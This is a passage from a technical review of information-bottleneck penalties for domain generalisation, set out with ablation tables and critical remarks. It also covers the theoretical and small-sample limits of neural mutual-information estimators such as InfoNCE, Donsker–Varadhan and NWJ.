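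Li and colleagues used ResNet-18 for VLCS and PACS, which is smaller than DomainBed's standard ResNet-50. If the baselines used ResNet-50, IIB was at a disadvantage on those two datasets.

These results do not isolate the effect of the bottleneck. Li and colleagues removed the I(X;Z) penalty only on synthetic data, in the experiment whose test figures are identical for two different datasets. The gain on Office-Home could therefore come from the penalty on I(Y;D|Z), the random encoder or the classifier design. They also compared IIB with IB-ERM only on synthetic data.

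IB-ERM is easier to interpret because it adds only a variance penalty to ERM. On Terra Incognita, Ahuja and colleagues report 56.4% for IB-ERM and 49.8% for ERM. This gain of 6.6 points is close to the nine points they found with COCO objects on new background colours. Background is a shortcut in both datasets, and an obvious one in Terra Incognita, where a fixed wildlife camera photographs every animal against the same scenery. But this is a single, noisy dataset. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study, Mixup beat ERM by 9.8 points at one camera site and lost to it by 2.4 at another, for an average gain of 1.7.

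Du and colleagues ran the cleanest of the early ablations for MetaVIB, which compares each image's encoding with class distributions from other domains. All four models use AlexNet, an older and smaller network. The baseline already infers a distribution over classifier weights, and the last two models each add a bottleneck penalty to it.

| Model | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fine-tuned | 72.0 | 69.3 |
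| Baseline with random classifier weights | 73.4 | 72.6 |
| Baseline with VIB | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| Baseline with MetaVIB | 74.5 | 75.7 |

Plain VIB adds 0.6 to 0.7 points. MetaVIB adds 1.2 points on VLCS and 3.1 on PACS, where the largest gain is on sketches, from 61.8% to 65.9%. Most of the benefit on PACS therefore comes from matching classes across domains rather than compression itself. Du and colleagues write that compression has no evident causal relation to generalisation. On Rotated MNIST, MetaVIB scored 97.1%, compared with 96.4% for the best earlier method they list.

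These gains are much smaller than the effect of changing the network. ERM with ResNet-50 reached 85.7% on PACS in DomainBed, ten percentage points above MetaVIB with AlexNet. Part of what the penalty did for AlexNet may be unnecessary in a network that starts with better features.

### Text anchors

Lyou and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains. Their penalty pulls image features towards a fixed text embedding of the class name, and they tested it on six datasets with many pretrained networks. With ResNet-50, their accuracies on the five natural DomainBed datasets average 75.2% (the paper reports 75.4%), compared with 68.3% for the best earlier methods. With CLIP's image encoder, the averages are 86.3% and 79.2%. On NICO++, a dataset in which the backgrounds change, ResNet-50 reached 95.7%, compared with 82.6% for the best competitor.

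The training loss has a classification term and two bottleneck terms. The classification term scores an image's features by their similarity to the text embedding of each class. The alignment term turns the mean feature vector of a class towards its text embedding. The compression term rewards a long mean vector. Every feature vector has length one, so the mean is long only if the images of a class have similar features. Lyou and colleagues removed the two bottleneck terms separately and together. With ResNet-50, they found:

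| Loss | Office-Home | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 73.4 | 92.6 | 35.5 |
| With alignment | 76.0 | 94.2 | 37.3 |
| With compression | 78.9 | 95.8 | 57.6 |
| With both | 79.0 | 96.9 | 58.3 |
| Best earlier method | 74.4 | 89.4 | 48.0 |

On PACS, the model beats earlier methods by three points even without a bottleneck, but on Office-Home and DomainNet its entire advantage comes from the bottleneck terms. The results on those two datasets are the most direct evidence so far that a penalty on superfluous information helps with natural images. Lyou and colleagues chose the penalty weights on PACS and used them for every dataset and network, so separate tuning for each dataset can't explain the gains.

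The effect on DomainNet is by far the largest and the hardest to explain. If a batch contains only one image of a class, the mean vector has length one whatever the encoder does, so the compression term has no effect on that class. Lyou and colleagues used a batch size of 64 for DomainNet, which has 345 classes. If 64 is the total over all domains and the classes are about equally common, a batch contains only about six pairs of images from the same class. It would be surprising if so few pairs raised accuracy by 22 points. The result is less puzzling if 64 is the number per domain, because each batch then contains far more pairs.

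The text matters more when there are more classes. On Office-Home, replacing the text embeddings with random fixed vectors gave 76.6%, above the best earlier method. Embeddings from MiniLM and MPNet, two models trained on text alone, did about as well as CLIP's. Most of the benefit on this dataset seems to come from giving each class the same fixed target across domains. On DomainNet, random vectors gave 36.4%, against 58.3% with text, so with hundreds of classes it matters that similar classes have similar targets.

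Pretraining also complicates these results, because a network may already have seen images much like those in the test domain. CLIP scores 96.1% on PACS with no training on that dataset. Lyou and colleagues therefore also tested DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, where they consider such leakage less likely. Their method averaged 84.9% on four datasets, against 81.3% for the best competitor, a lead about half as large as with ResNet-50.

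The same experiment agrees with DomainBed's finding, using newer networks. A linear classifier on frozen DINOv2 features, about the simplest possible baseline, averaged 80.1%, while four specialised methods scored between 69.7% and 81.3%. However, the comparison for RegNetY, pretrained on ImageNet-12K, is unreliable. Its baseline figures, for both the linear classifier and a method called MIRO, are identical to those for ResNet-50 on all four datasets, probably because someone copied them by mistake.

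### Detecting generated images

Detectors of AI-generated images face a domain shift whenever someone releases a new generator. In *EIB-Net*, Zhang, Ma and Cao (2026) combine a VIB layer with a rule for choosing which part of the image to use. The rule divides the image into 16 patches and keeps the smoothest, on the theory that generators make their most revealing mistakes in plain areas such as sky. They call the smoothness score "image entropy", but it is a sum of differences between neighbouring pixels, not an information-theoretic entropy. A ResNet-50 processes the patch, and the VIB layer compresses the result to 256 noisy coordinates.

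Zhang and colleagues trained on images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested on eight generators from the GenImage benchmark. A plain ResNet-50 averaged 75.1%. Patch selection raised this to 80.6%, and adding the VIB layer raised it to 83.5%. The ablation thus isolates the VIB layer's gain of 2.9 points, about half the gain from patch selection. They used a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

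EIB-Net's 83.5%, reported as an average over unseen generators, includes the training generator and two others on which the plain ResNet-50 scores above 98%. On the remaining five generators, EIB-Net averages 73.7% and the plain network 60.4%. PatchCraft, an earlier detector without a bottleneck, averages 78.2% on those five. EIB-Net has the higher overall average only because PatchCraft does worse on the three easy generators.

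The tests on familiar generators also contain a discrepancy. With 20% of the training data for a set of generated faces, the main ablation gives 95.9% for patch selection alone and 97.2% with the bottleneck. The supplement lists the same 97.2% for patch selection on a ResNet-50. The bottleneck added either 1.2 points or nothing, depending on which report is right.

### What the model loses

A feature that does not help predict the training labels may be useful later. Lyou and colleagues looked for such cases on Office-Home by comparing their model with VL2V, a method that also learns from CLIP's image features. Their model was right on 13.4% of images where VL2V was wrong, but wrong on 7.1% where VL2V was right. Many of these failures involved objects that are hard to recognise without their surroundings. The model mistook an oven for a printer and a trash can for a bucket. The kitchen behind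 the oven was good evidence of what the object was, even though it counts as a spurious feature in this benchmark.

Compression can also remove the information a model needs to recognize inputs it should refuse to classify. Suppose a hospital trains a network to distinguish diseases on chest X-rays. The features that identify an image as an X-ray don't help with the diagnosis, since every training image has them. But without them the network can't tell that someone has given it a photograph of a cat. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves that when training uses a single domain, a minimal sufficient representation contains no information about the features that identify the domain, if these are independent of the features that determine the class. This is close to a special case of Achille and Soatto's bound, because such features are nuisances within one domain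 and minimality removes all nuisances.

Yang and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by training them on 11 datasets that each cover one narrow domain, such as satellite images, pathology slides or playing cards, with a third of the classes held out. They measured how well various detectors flagged as unfamiliar both the held-out classes and images from other domains, such as handwritten digits and street numbers. The table gives the false alarm rate, the percentage of familiar images that a detector wrongly rejects when it is strict enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The figures are averages over ten of the datasets, with a fine-tuned ResNet-50 as the classifier.

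| Detector | False alarms, new classes | False alarms, foreign domains |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's highest class probability | 61.8 | 38.9 |
| Nearest neighbours in the classifier's features | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance in the classifier's features | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Nearest neighbours in pretrained DINOv2 features | 79.7 | 0.9 |
| DINOv2 filter, then neighbours in the classifier's features | 64.3 | 2.5 |

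DINOv2 features, without training on the narrow domain, detect foreign images almost perfectly but detect new classes poorly. Using them as a filter before the classifier's own detector works nearly as well as the better method on each task. The filter can fail if the training set contains odd images. Yang and colleagues left a rock dataset that includes a photo of a marble countertop out of these averages. On that dataset, false alarms for foreign images stayed at 52.5%.

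Much of the domain information must still be in the features, but the class probabilities make poor use of it. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from the class centres relative to their spread, uses the same trained network but has fewer than half as many false alarms as the class probabilities. On the kidney tissue dataset, the rates are 3.8% for the detector and 76.6% for the class probabilities. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the information directly, and that poor detection is compatible with a large amount of it. For a model trained on colon pathology, the false alarm rate on MNIST digits was 38.2%. The abstract gives it as 53%, which is the average over eight foreign datasets.

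None of these networks had a bottleneck penalty. A penalty moves a network toward the case the theorem describes, so it would probably make foreign inputs harder to detect, but the study doesn't test this. Either way, the filter suggests that a simple precaution is to compress the features the classifier uses and keep an uncompressed set for deciding whether to trust the classifier.

Compression can also remove features that help with the task. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* that the VIB penalty puts the same pressure on every coordinate of Z, so weak but useful features disappear along with the noise. They are concerned with small experimental datasets, such as data on cement mixtures, where measurement noise can easily hide a weak effect.

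In the XOR example, a mild penalty removed the XOR bit because the bit improved prediction by only 0.049 nats beyond what X₃ provided, while adding 0.611 nats to I(X;Z). That calculation used exact mutual information, so a tighter bound would not solve the problem. The objective drops any feature that improves training predictions too little for the information it adds to I(X;Z).

Ning and colleagues' remedy uses two encoders. One produces task features under the usual VIB penalty, and the other produces "noise" features under a much weaker penalty. A second predictor estimates the target from both sets of features. Without it, the noise encoder could output random numbers unrelated to the input. A discriminator is trained to distinguish true pairs of task and noise features from pairs shuffled between examples. The encoders are trained to make the two kinds of pairs indistinguishable, which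 would make the two sets of features independent. The noise features then go to another block of the same design, which is meant to extract any useful information the previous block missed.

The model has a reported R² of 0.897 on cement mixtures outside its training data, so it explains about 90% of the variance in the target, and it reportedly outperforms competing methods. The system adds encoders, layers and an adversary to VIB, so we can't tell from its overall score whether the improvement comes from recovering weak features. The separation also depends on the discriminator, which can miss a dependence just as a weak domain adversary can.

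## Proved limits on estimating mutual information from few samples

Test accuracy does not measure how much information a penalty removed. If the encoder has a known density, the rate is an upper bound on I(X;Z). For other pairs of variables, such as the features and the domain, only samples may be available. Several popular estimators use these samples to train a network that maximises a lower bound on the mutual information. Theorems show that the number of samples these bounds require can grow exponentially with the mutual information.

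### Three lower bounds

Call the two variables A and B. A true pair comes from a single example, such as an image's features and its domain. An independent pair combines the a of one example with the b of another, chosen at random. The density ratio

r(a,b) = p(a,b) / [p(a) p(b)]

measures how much more often a pair occurs than it would if A and B were independent. Mutual information is the average of ln r over true pairs. Since r is unknown, the estimators train a critic f(a,b), a network that gives each pair a score, to approximate ln r.

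The Donsker–Varadhan (DV) bound is

I(A;B) ≥ average over true pairs of f − ln (average over independent pairs of e^f)

The bound is exact when f equals ln r plus any constant. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, built an estimator called MINE on this bound. At each step, MINE takes a batch of true pairs, shuffles the b's to make independent pairs, evaluates the right side of the bound on both sets and adjusts the critic's weights to increase that value. Belghazi and colleagues also used MINE as a bottleneck penalty in place of VIB's rate, so the encoder learned to reduce a lower bound.

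The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids the logarithm of an average:

I(A;B) ≥ average over true pairs of f − average over independent pairs of e^(f−1)

The critic again learns by gradient ascent on the right side. For any given critic, NWJ is no higher than DV, and it is exact only when f = 1 + ln r. Its advantage is that sample averages give an unbiased estimate of the bound, which they do not for DV. DV subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is too low on average, so the estimate is pushed up. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* therefore points out that a DV value computed from samples is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

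For the two coins that agree nine times in ten, r is 1.8 for a match and 0.2 for a mismatch. With exact averages and the best critic, DV gives 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 − ln 1 = 0.368 nats, the true mutual information. If the critic doubles every score, DV drops to 0.241 nats.

Van den Oord and colleagues introduced InfoNCE in 2018 as a way to learn representations. It takes a batch of n true pairs and compares each a with every b in the batch:

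InfoNCE = average over i of ln [ e^f(aᵢ,bᵢ) / ( (1/n) Σⱼ e^f(aᵢ,bⱼ) ) ]

The critic is trained as a classifier to pick the true partner of aᵢ from n candidates. InfoNCE is ln n minus the classifier's cross-entropy loss, and its average over batches is a lower bound on I(A;B).

### Why InfoNCE cannot exceed ln n

The n candidates include the true partner, so the sum over j is at least e^f(aᵢ,bᵢ). The fraction is therefore at most n, and its logarithm is at most ln n. This limit holds for every critic and every batch, so averaging over more batches doesn't raise it.

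The ceiling is 4.16 nats for a batch of 64 and 8.32 nats for a batch of 4,096. Raising it to 10 nats requires a batch of about 22,000, and a critic that takes a and b together as its input must then score all 485 million combinations.

InfoNCE underestimates mutual information even when the true value is below the estimator's ceiling. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) show that with the best critic, InfoNCE equals a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is smaller than the mutual information for any finite batch unless A and B are independent. For example, if A is a fair coin flip and B is a copy of it, the mutual information is 0.693 nats. The best critic gives 0.347 nats with a batch of two and 0.685 with a batch of 64, so in this case the shortfall shrinks quickly as the batch grows.

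When the true value is far above the ceiling, changing it hardly changes the estimate. Suppose an encoder gives each of 20,000 equally common images its own code, so that I(X;Z) is 9.9 nats. Merging the codes into 1,000 equal groups removes 3.0 nats. With a batch of 64 and the best critic, InfoNCE falls only from 4.157 to 4.116 nats. A penalty based on this estimate would barely reward the encoder for the compression.

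Chen, Gan and colleagues (2021) describe the same problem in *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* for training meant to increase mutual information. The gradient of InfoNCE is the gradient of the true partner's score minus a weighted average of the gradients of all candidates' scores. Near the ceiling, almost all the weight is on the true partner, so the two terms nearly cancel, and the remainder is small enough for rounding errors to corrupt it.

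### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

The DV formula has no such ceiling, but *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) shows that the difficulty is general. Suppose the sample contains N true pairs and N independent pairs, and the critic's scores lie between 0 and F. The highest possible DV estimate is F, reached when every true pair scores F and every independent pair scores 0.

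However, an event with a probability of 1/N has at least a one in four chance of never occurring in N draws. It is therefore quite possible that one in N of all independent pairs would also score F, but that none of them is in the sample. The average of e^f over independent pairs is then at least e^F/N, and the true DV value is at most

F − ln (e^F/N) = ln N

With N = 1,000 and F = 20, the sample estimate is 20 nats, while the true Donsker-Varadhan (DV) value could be below 7 nats. A high-confidence lower bound has to allow for pairs missing from the sample, so it can't exceed ln N.

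McAllester and Stratos then prove a limit for every lower bound on a KL divergence KL(p‖q), even if the estimator knows p exactly and needs samples only from q. For mutual information, p is the distribution of true pairs and q that of independent pairs. The proof constructs an impostor:

q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p

Since q̃ is at least p/N everywhere, KL(p‖q̃) is at most ln N. With a probability of at least one quarter, a sample of N draws from q̃ contains nothing from the added part, and then it has the same distribution as a sample from q. An estimator that must be right about q̃ therefore has to stay at or below ln N on nearly all samples from q, however large KL(p‖q) is. If the estimator may fail on 1% of samples from q̃, it can exceed ln N on at most 4% of samples from q.

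The theorem for mutual information covers estimators that receive only N true pairs. Suppose an estimator gives a valid lower bound with a probability of at least 99% for every possible distribution. Then, for any distribution and any N of at least 50, its output is at most

2 ln N + 5

with a probability of at least 96%.

The proof uses entropy because, for discrete variables, I(A;B) is at most H(A), so a guaranteed lower bound on mutual information is also a guaranteed lower bound on entropy. The impostor keeps the most common values of A, a few dozen times N² of them, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over an equal number of other values, so its entropy is less than 2 ln N + 5. In a sample of N from either distribution, the rare values almost never repeat. Entropy doesn't depend on the names of the values, so an estimator can only use the pattern of repeats, which looks the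 same for both distributions. The limit extends to continuous variables because sorting their values into bins can approximate their mutual information as closely as desired.

For the 9,991 images of PACS, the limit is 23.4 nats. A batch of 64 restricts InfoNCE to 4.16 nats even if training uses the whole dataset, so its ceiling is much lower than the theorem's limit. With all 70,000 MNIST images, the limit is 27.3 nats. Alemi and colleagues measured rates of up to 69 nats on MNIST. If the true information in such a model were that high, no one could prove it from the samples alone using an estimator that is valid for every distribution.

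These theorems contradict a result in the MINE paper. Belghazi and colleagues claimed that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with M, the largest score the critic can give. Their proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of a sample average using the range of the quantity being averaged. McAllester and Stratos found that the proof uses the range of the scores f for the exponentials e^f as well. The required sample size depends on the square of the range. For M = 10, M² is 100, but the square of e^M is about 485 million. The corrected sample size therefore grows exponentially with M, and M must be at least as large as the mutual information for the critic to represent ln r. The error does not affect the paper's separate theorem that MINE converges as the number of samples goes to infinity.

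### Noise with a perfect critic

*Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that NWJ remains noisy even with the best possible critic. With that critic, the second term of NWJ is the sample average of r over independent pairs. Its true value is 1, but its variance can be very large.

The proof is short. The average of r² over independent pairs equals the average of r over true pairs, because weighting independent pairs by r turns them into true pairs. The average of r is at least e raised to the average of ln r, which is e^I. The variance of r over independent pairs is therefore at least e^I − 1, and with n independent pairs

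variance of NWJ ≥ (e^I − 1)/n

| True value, in nats | Smallest standard deviation with 64 pairs | Pairs needed for a standard deviation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.13 | at least 100 |
| 2 | 0.32 | at least 640 |
| 10 | 18.6 | at least 2.2 million |

Most of the noise comes from rare batches. Suppose B is a copy of A and both take about 22,000 equally common values, so that I is 10 nats. The ratio r is about 22,000 when the two values in a pair match and 0 otherwise. A batch of 64 independent pairs usually contains no match, and NWJ gives 11 nats. About one batch in 344 contains a match, and NWJ gives −333 nats. The average is 10, the correct value, but someone who looked at a few dozen batches would probably see 11 every time and conclude that the estimate was stable.

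The noise in an estimate can also exceed the true value when that value is small. In the toy example with two similar training domains, a representation of shape and background had 0.010 nats of information about the domain. With 64 pairs, the standard deviation of the NWJ estimate is at least 0.0125 nats.

For DV, Song and Ermon prove the same exponential growth only in the limit of large n. A less accurate critic can reduce the noise, but it makes the bound looser. Their estimator, SMILE, clips e^f in the average over independent pairs so that no single pair can dominate. Clipping can make that average too small and the estimate too high, so SMILE is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* proposes a family of bounds between NWJ and InfoNCE. A weight α between 0 and 1 raises the ceiling to ln(n/α), or 8.8 nats for n = 64 and α = 0.01, but the estimates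 are noisier than InfoNCE's.

### The difference of entropies

McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee. Their alternative starts from I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) and trains two models, q(a) to predict A on its own and q(a|b) to predict A from B. The estimate is the first model's cross-entropy loss minus the second's. With exact averages it equals

I(A;B) + KL(p(a)‖q(a)) − average over b of KL(p(a|b)‖q(a|b))

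The estimate can therefore err in either direction, like the invariant information bottleneck's estimate of I(Y;D|Z).

In return, the exponential disappears, because cross-entropy is an ordinary average of losses. If no loss exceeds 20 nats, 10,000 fresh samples determine a model's average loss to within 0.27 nats with 95% confidence, however large the entropy is. The remaining error comes from how well the models fit, and its size can't be determined from the estimate.

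McAllester and Stratos tried this on pairs of related news articles and estimated 83 nats of mutual information. For randomly shuffled pairs, which should have about zero, the estimate was −1.6 nats. Mutual information is never negative, so this error illustrates the lost guarantee, though it is small next to 83 nats. On artificial data with a true value of 106 nats, the method estimated 104, while InfoNCE reached only its ceiling of 4.85.

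### What the theorems leave open

These limits apply to guaranteed lower bounds on large values of mutual information. The information that features carry about the domain cannot exceed the domain's entropy, which for a handful of domains is well below all of these limits. The ln n limit is therefore not a concern when testing whether the features reveal the domain, though noise and weak critics still are.

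An estimator can also output a large number that is not guaranteed to be a lower bound. Ryu and colleagues distinguish estimators that evaluate a lower bound from those that learn r and average its logarithm over true pairs. The theorems cover the first kind, even if the critic was trained with some other loss. The second kind avoids the ceiling but has no guarantee. It also doesn't work with an InfoNCE critic, because multiplying r by any function of a leaves InfoNCE unchanged, so the critic never learns the correct scale. Ryu and colleagues fix the scale by adding a "none of the candidates is the true partner" option to the classification task.

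Assumptions about the data can remove these limits. If A and B are jointly Gaussian with one coordinate each, their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. The standard error of an estimate based on the sample correlation is about |ρ|/√N, so 1,000 samples give an error of about 0.03 nats even when the true value is 10 nats. The limits do not apply here because their proofs rely on impostor distributions that are not Gaussian. Numerical precision can still be a problem. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* that single-precision arithmetic can hardly distinguish ρ from 1 once the mutual information exceeds about 6.6 nats.

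Weaker assumptions help less. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) proves error bounds for MINE that account for the network's finite size, but these also hold only under certain conditions. Foresti and colleagues analyse a newer kind of estimator based on diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. It does not rely on a lower bound, and the number of samples it needs grows more slowly than the mutual information I if the gradient of the log density changes smoothly. For a pair of Gaussian coordinates, however, the steepness of that change grows roughly as e^(2I), so the number of samples needed again grows exponentially unless the information is spread over many coordinates.

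The theorems do not apply to the VIB rate either, because it is an upper bound and the encoder's density is known. With a Gaussian encoder and a standard normal r(z), a formula gives each image's value exactly, and the rate is the average of these values. If their standard deviation is about 5 nats, a batch of 64 estimates the rate with a standard error of about 0.6 nats, whether the rate is 6 nats or 60. The calculation doesn't require learning a density ratio or averaging an exponential. The rate still overestimates the mutual information when r(z) is a poor match for p(z).

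An obvious way to improve that match is to replace r(z) with the average of the encoder's densities over the batch, which approximates p(z). The penalty becomes

average over i of ln [ p(zᵢ|xᵢ) / ( (1/n) Σⱼ p(zᵢ|xⱼ) ) ]

But the sum now includes the image's own density, p(zᵢ|xᵢ), so the fraction is at most n and the estimate is again capped at ln n. The formula is InfoNCE with ln p(z|x) as the critic, and including that density turns an upper bound into a lower one. For 1,000 equally common images with clearly distinct codes, the true value is 6.9 nats, but the formula gives 4.12 nats with a batch of 64. At that batch size, the estimate cannot exceed 4.16 nats, however large the true value is.

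*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* shows that leaving the image's own density out of the sum and dividing by n − 1 restores an upper bound on average. This version has no ceiling, but it can be far too high with small batches. For example, if a dataset has 1,000 equally common images whose codes all lie ten standard deviations apart, the true information is 6.9 nats, but the bound is about 50 nats with two images per batch.

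## What few classes, few domains and few examples per class do to the estimates

The limits in the last section concern large amounts of information. Labels and domains carry small amounts, which are hard to estimate for other reasons, depending on what is scarce. A dataset may have a million images but only two classes, or only three domains, or a thousand classes of which some have five images each. These shortages distort different terms of the loss, although people call them all "too little data". Collecting more images from the same classes and domains helps only when some classes have too few examples.

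### Few classes

Since I(Z;Y) is H(Y) − H(Y|Z), it cannot exceed H(Y), which is at most ln C for C classes. This upper bound is 0.693 nats for two classes, 2.30 for ten and 5.84 for the 345 classes of DomainNet.

InfoNCE, which scores how well a critic picks the true partner out of a batch, still falls short, because labels repeat within a batch. Suppose the features identify the class perfectly. The critic can rule out the wrong labels, but it can't choose among the k members of the batch that share the right one. In a batch of n, such an image contributes ln(n/k). With two equally common classes and a random batch of 4, k is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, and the average is

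(1/8) ln 4 + (3/8) ln 2 + (3/8) ln (4/3) + (1/8) ln 1 = 0.54 nats

although the true value is 0.693. The same calculation for other cases gives the highest average that any critic can reach with perfect features:

| Classes | True I(Z;Y) | InfoNCE, batch of 4 | InfoNCE, batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.54 | 0.685 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.19 | 2.23 |
| 65 | 4.17 | 1.35 | 3.60 |

With two classes and an ordinary batch size, the error is about 1%. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (Lee and Rhee, 2024) tests such a case by pairing different images of the same handwritten digit, using only zeros and ones, so that the two images share exactly one bit. With a batch of 64, InfoNCE gave 0.984 to 0.986 bits, against a theoretical maximum of 0.989. The Donsker–Varadhan bound, which can reach the full one bit, gave 0.996 or 0.997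 on the same images, so the critic was not the main source of the error.

InfoNCE is guaranteed to be a lower bound on mutual information only when batches are drawn at random. If each batch is instead filled with equal numbers of each class, perhaps because classes are few or uneven, its members are no longer independent. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) points out that InfoNCE is then neither a lower nor an upper bound. Suppose the label and the feature are fair coins that agree nine times in ten, and each label is compared with both features in a batch of two. The true mutual information is 0.368 nats. Random batches give at most 0.184 on average. If every batch has one example of each class, a trained critic can reach 0.514, because when the two features differ, both almost certainly match their labels.

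CLUB has the opposite fault. It subtracts the average log-probability that a classifier gives to random labels from the average for true ones, and a confident classifier gives a wrong label a very low log-probability. For two balanced labels and a classifier that is right with probability p, and knows it, CLUB equals

(p − ½) ln [p/(1 − p)]

| Confidence, p | True value | CLUB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.88 |
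| 0.99 | 0.637 | 2.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.685 | 3.45 |

The last figure is five times the most that two labels can carry, and CLUB has no upper limit as p approaches 1. Researchers usually compute CLUB in order to minimize it, for example when Z should not reveal which of two domains an image came from. An encoder that reduces the domain classifier's confidence from 0.999 to 0.99 then lowers the penalty by 1.2 nats while removing only 0.05 nats of information. This error is avoidable when there are only two labels. CLUB averages the logarithm of the predicted probability, whereas mutual information requires the logarithm of the average, which is easy to compute for two labels. Here the average is one half, which gives the correct 0.685 nats at a confidence of 0.999.

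A small label set also leaves most of Z unconstrained, even when the label term is estimated well. If I(X;Z) is 7 nats, at least 6.3 of them are superfluous with two classes, compared with at least 4.7 with ten. A background with two values can fully determine a two-class label, but an encoder trained on ten classes would have to keep other information too.

### Few domains

The number of domains caps I(Z;D) and I(Y;D|Z) in the same way. Neither is hard to estimate for the domains at hand if each has many images, but the domains themselves are a small sample.

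Suppose the background agrees with the animal's shape 90% of the time in four fifths of all domains, and 10% of the time in the rest. Over all domains, I(Y;D|Z) for a representation of the background alone is 0.248 nats, a strong signal. But if three training domains are drawn at random, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all are of the common kind. I(Y;D|Z) over those three domains is then exactly zero, and more photographs from them would not change it. With ten training domains, the chance falls to 11%.

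Spurious features can also combine into something that looks invariant even when each of them changes. Suppose the greenness of the ground averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels in one training domain, and 0 for both animals in the other. The brightness of the sky follows the same pattern with the domains swapped, and both features have independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Their sum then averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels in both domains, with noise variance 2. If the animals are equally common, I(Z;D), I(Z;D|Y) and I(Y;D|Z) are all zero for the sum, so none of the domain penalties would remove it. A classifier that uses the sum is right 76% of the time in both training domains. In a new domain where both features average −1 for cows and +1 for camels, it is right 8% of the time.

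A third training domain, in which greenness averages −1 for cows and brightness is again irrelevant, would rule out every such combination. Li and colleagues summarise the general result for linear models from *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020). Roughly, each additional domain exposes one more spurious feature, and if there are fewer domains than spurious features, some combination of them appears invariant. Li and colleagues call these features pseudo-invariant, and their method, the invariant information bottleneck (IIB), penalises I(X;Z) partly to drop them. As in the earlier examples, the penalty works only if the real features make the combination redundant.

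Too few domains make the estimates of the domain terms too low. The error comes from the data rather than the estimator, so a tighter bound would still give zero. The shortage of domains is the hardest of the three to fix, because photographs have far more features than any benchmark has domains.

### Few examples per class

With few examples, the simplest estimates of mutual information tend to be too high. Independent variables have zero mutual information, but a small sample of them nearly always shows some accidental pattern. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains that information cannot be negative, so when the true value is zero, noise can only push the estimate up.

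For a histogram one can say by how much. The entropy computed from N samples in K bins is too low on average by about (K − 1)/2N, because the sample misses some values and makes others look more common than they are. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, applies this to the formula I(A;B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A,B). If A has R bins and B has C classes, the joint histogram has RC cells. Its entropy has the largest error and enters with a minus sign, so the mutual information is too high by about

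(RC − 1)/2N − (R − 1)/2N − (C − 1)/2N = (R − 1)(C − 1)/2N

With 10 feature bins and 50 images, the large-sample formula gives a bias of 0.09 nats for two classes and 0.81 for ten. Although ten classes spread the 50 images over 100 cells, the exact average bias is also 0.81 when all cells are equally likely.

Bâ's example is a simulated insurance portfolio with three age groups and four levels of claim. Age and claims share only 0.0097 nats, and with 100 policyholders the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times the true value. Subtracting the bias centres the estimate on the true value, but a single estimate still has a standard deviation of about 0.02 nats, so one such sample can hardly show that age and claims are related. Bâ calls the correction negligible from 500 policyholders on. That seems too generous, because the bias is then still 0.006 nats, more than half the true value.

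The correction can also make the estimate worse, because it assumes that every combination of feature and class can occur, and with a good feature most combinations can't. Suppose ten feature values match ten classes one to one. The true mutual information is 2.30 nats, and with 50 images the histogram gives about 2.21, which is slightly low. Subtracting the correction of 0.81 lowers it to 1.40. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) therefore recommends a smaller correction, based on the effective number of degrees of freedom, when some cells are empty. Shuffling the labels and subtracting the information that remains also overcorrects, because shuffling fills cells that are empty in the real data. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, which presents software for brain recordings, found that a shuffling correction of this kind severely underestimated the information. In the same simulation,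 two better corrections were accurate with about three trials per stimulus for each possible response, while the plain histogram needed about 100. For ten feature bins, that would be 30 images per class instead of 1,000.

The histogram estimate fails completely when nearly every feature value occurs only once. If 500 images have 500 different codes, each code occurs with only one label, and the estimate equals H(Y) even if the labels are random. *Estimating the Mutual Information Between Two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (Hernández and Samengo, 2019) uses the few codes that occur more than once. Suppose there are two balanced labels and 100 codes that occur exactly twice. If the labels are unrelated to the codes, about 50 of these pairs should have mixed labels. If only 20 do, the codes must carry information. The method uses a prior that describes how much the label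 probabilities vary from code to code, chosen to best explain the proportion of mixed pairs. When most codes occur only once, the estimate is close to the average information under that prior, which is about 0.38 nats in this example.

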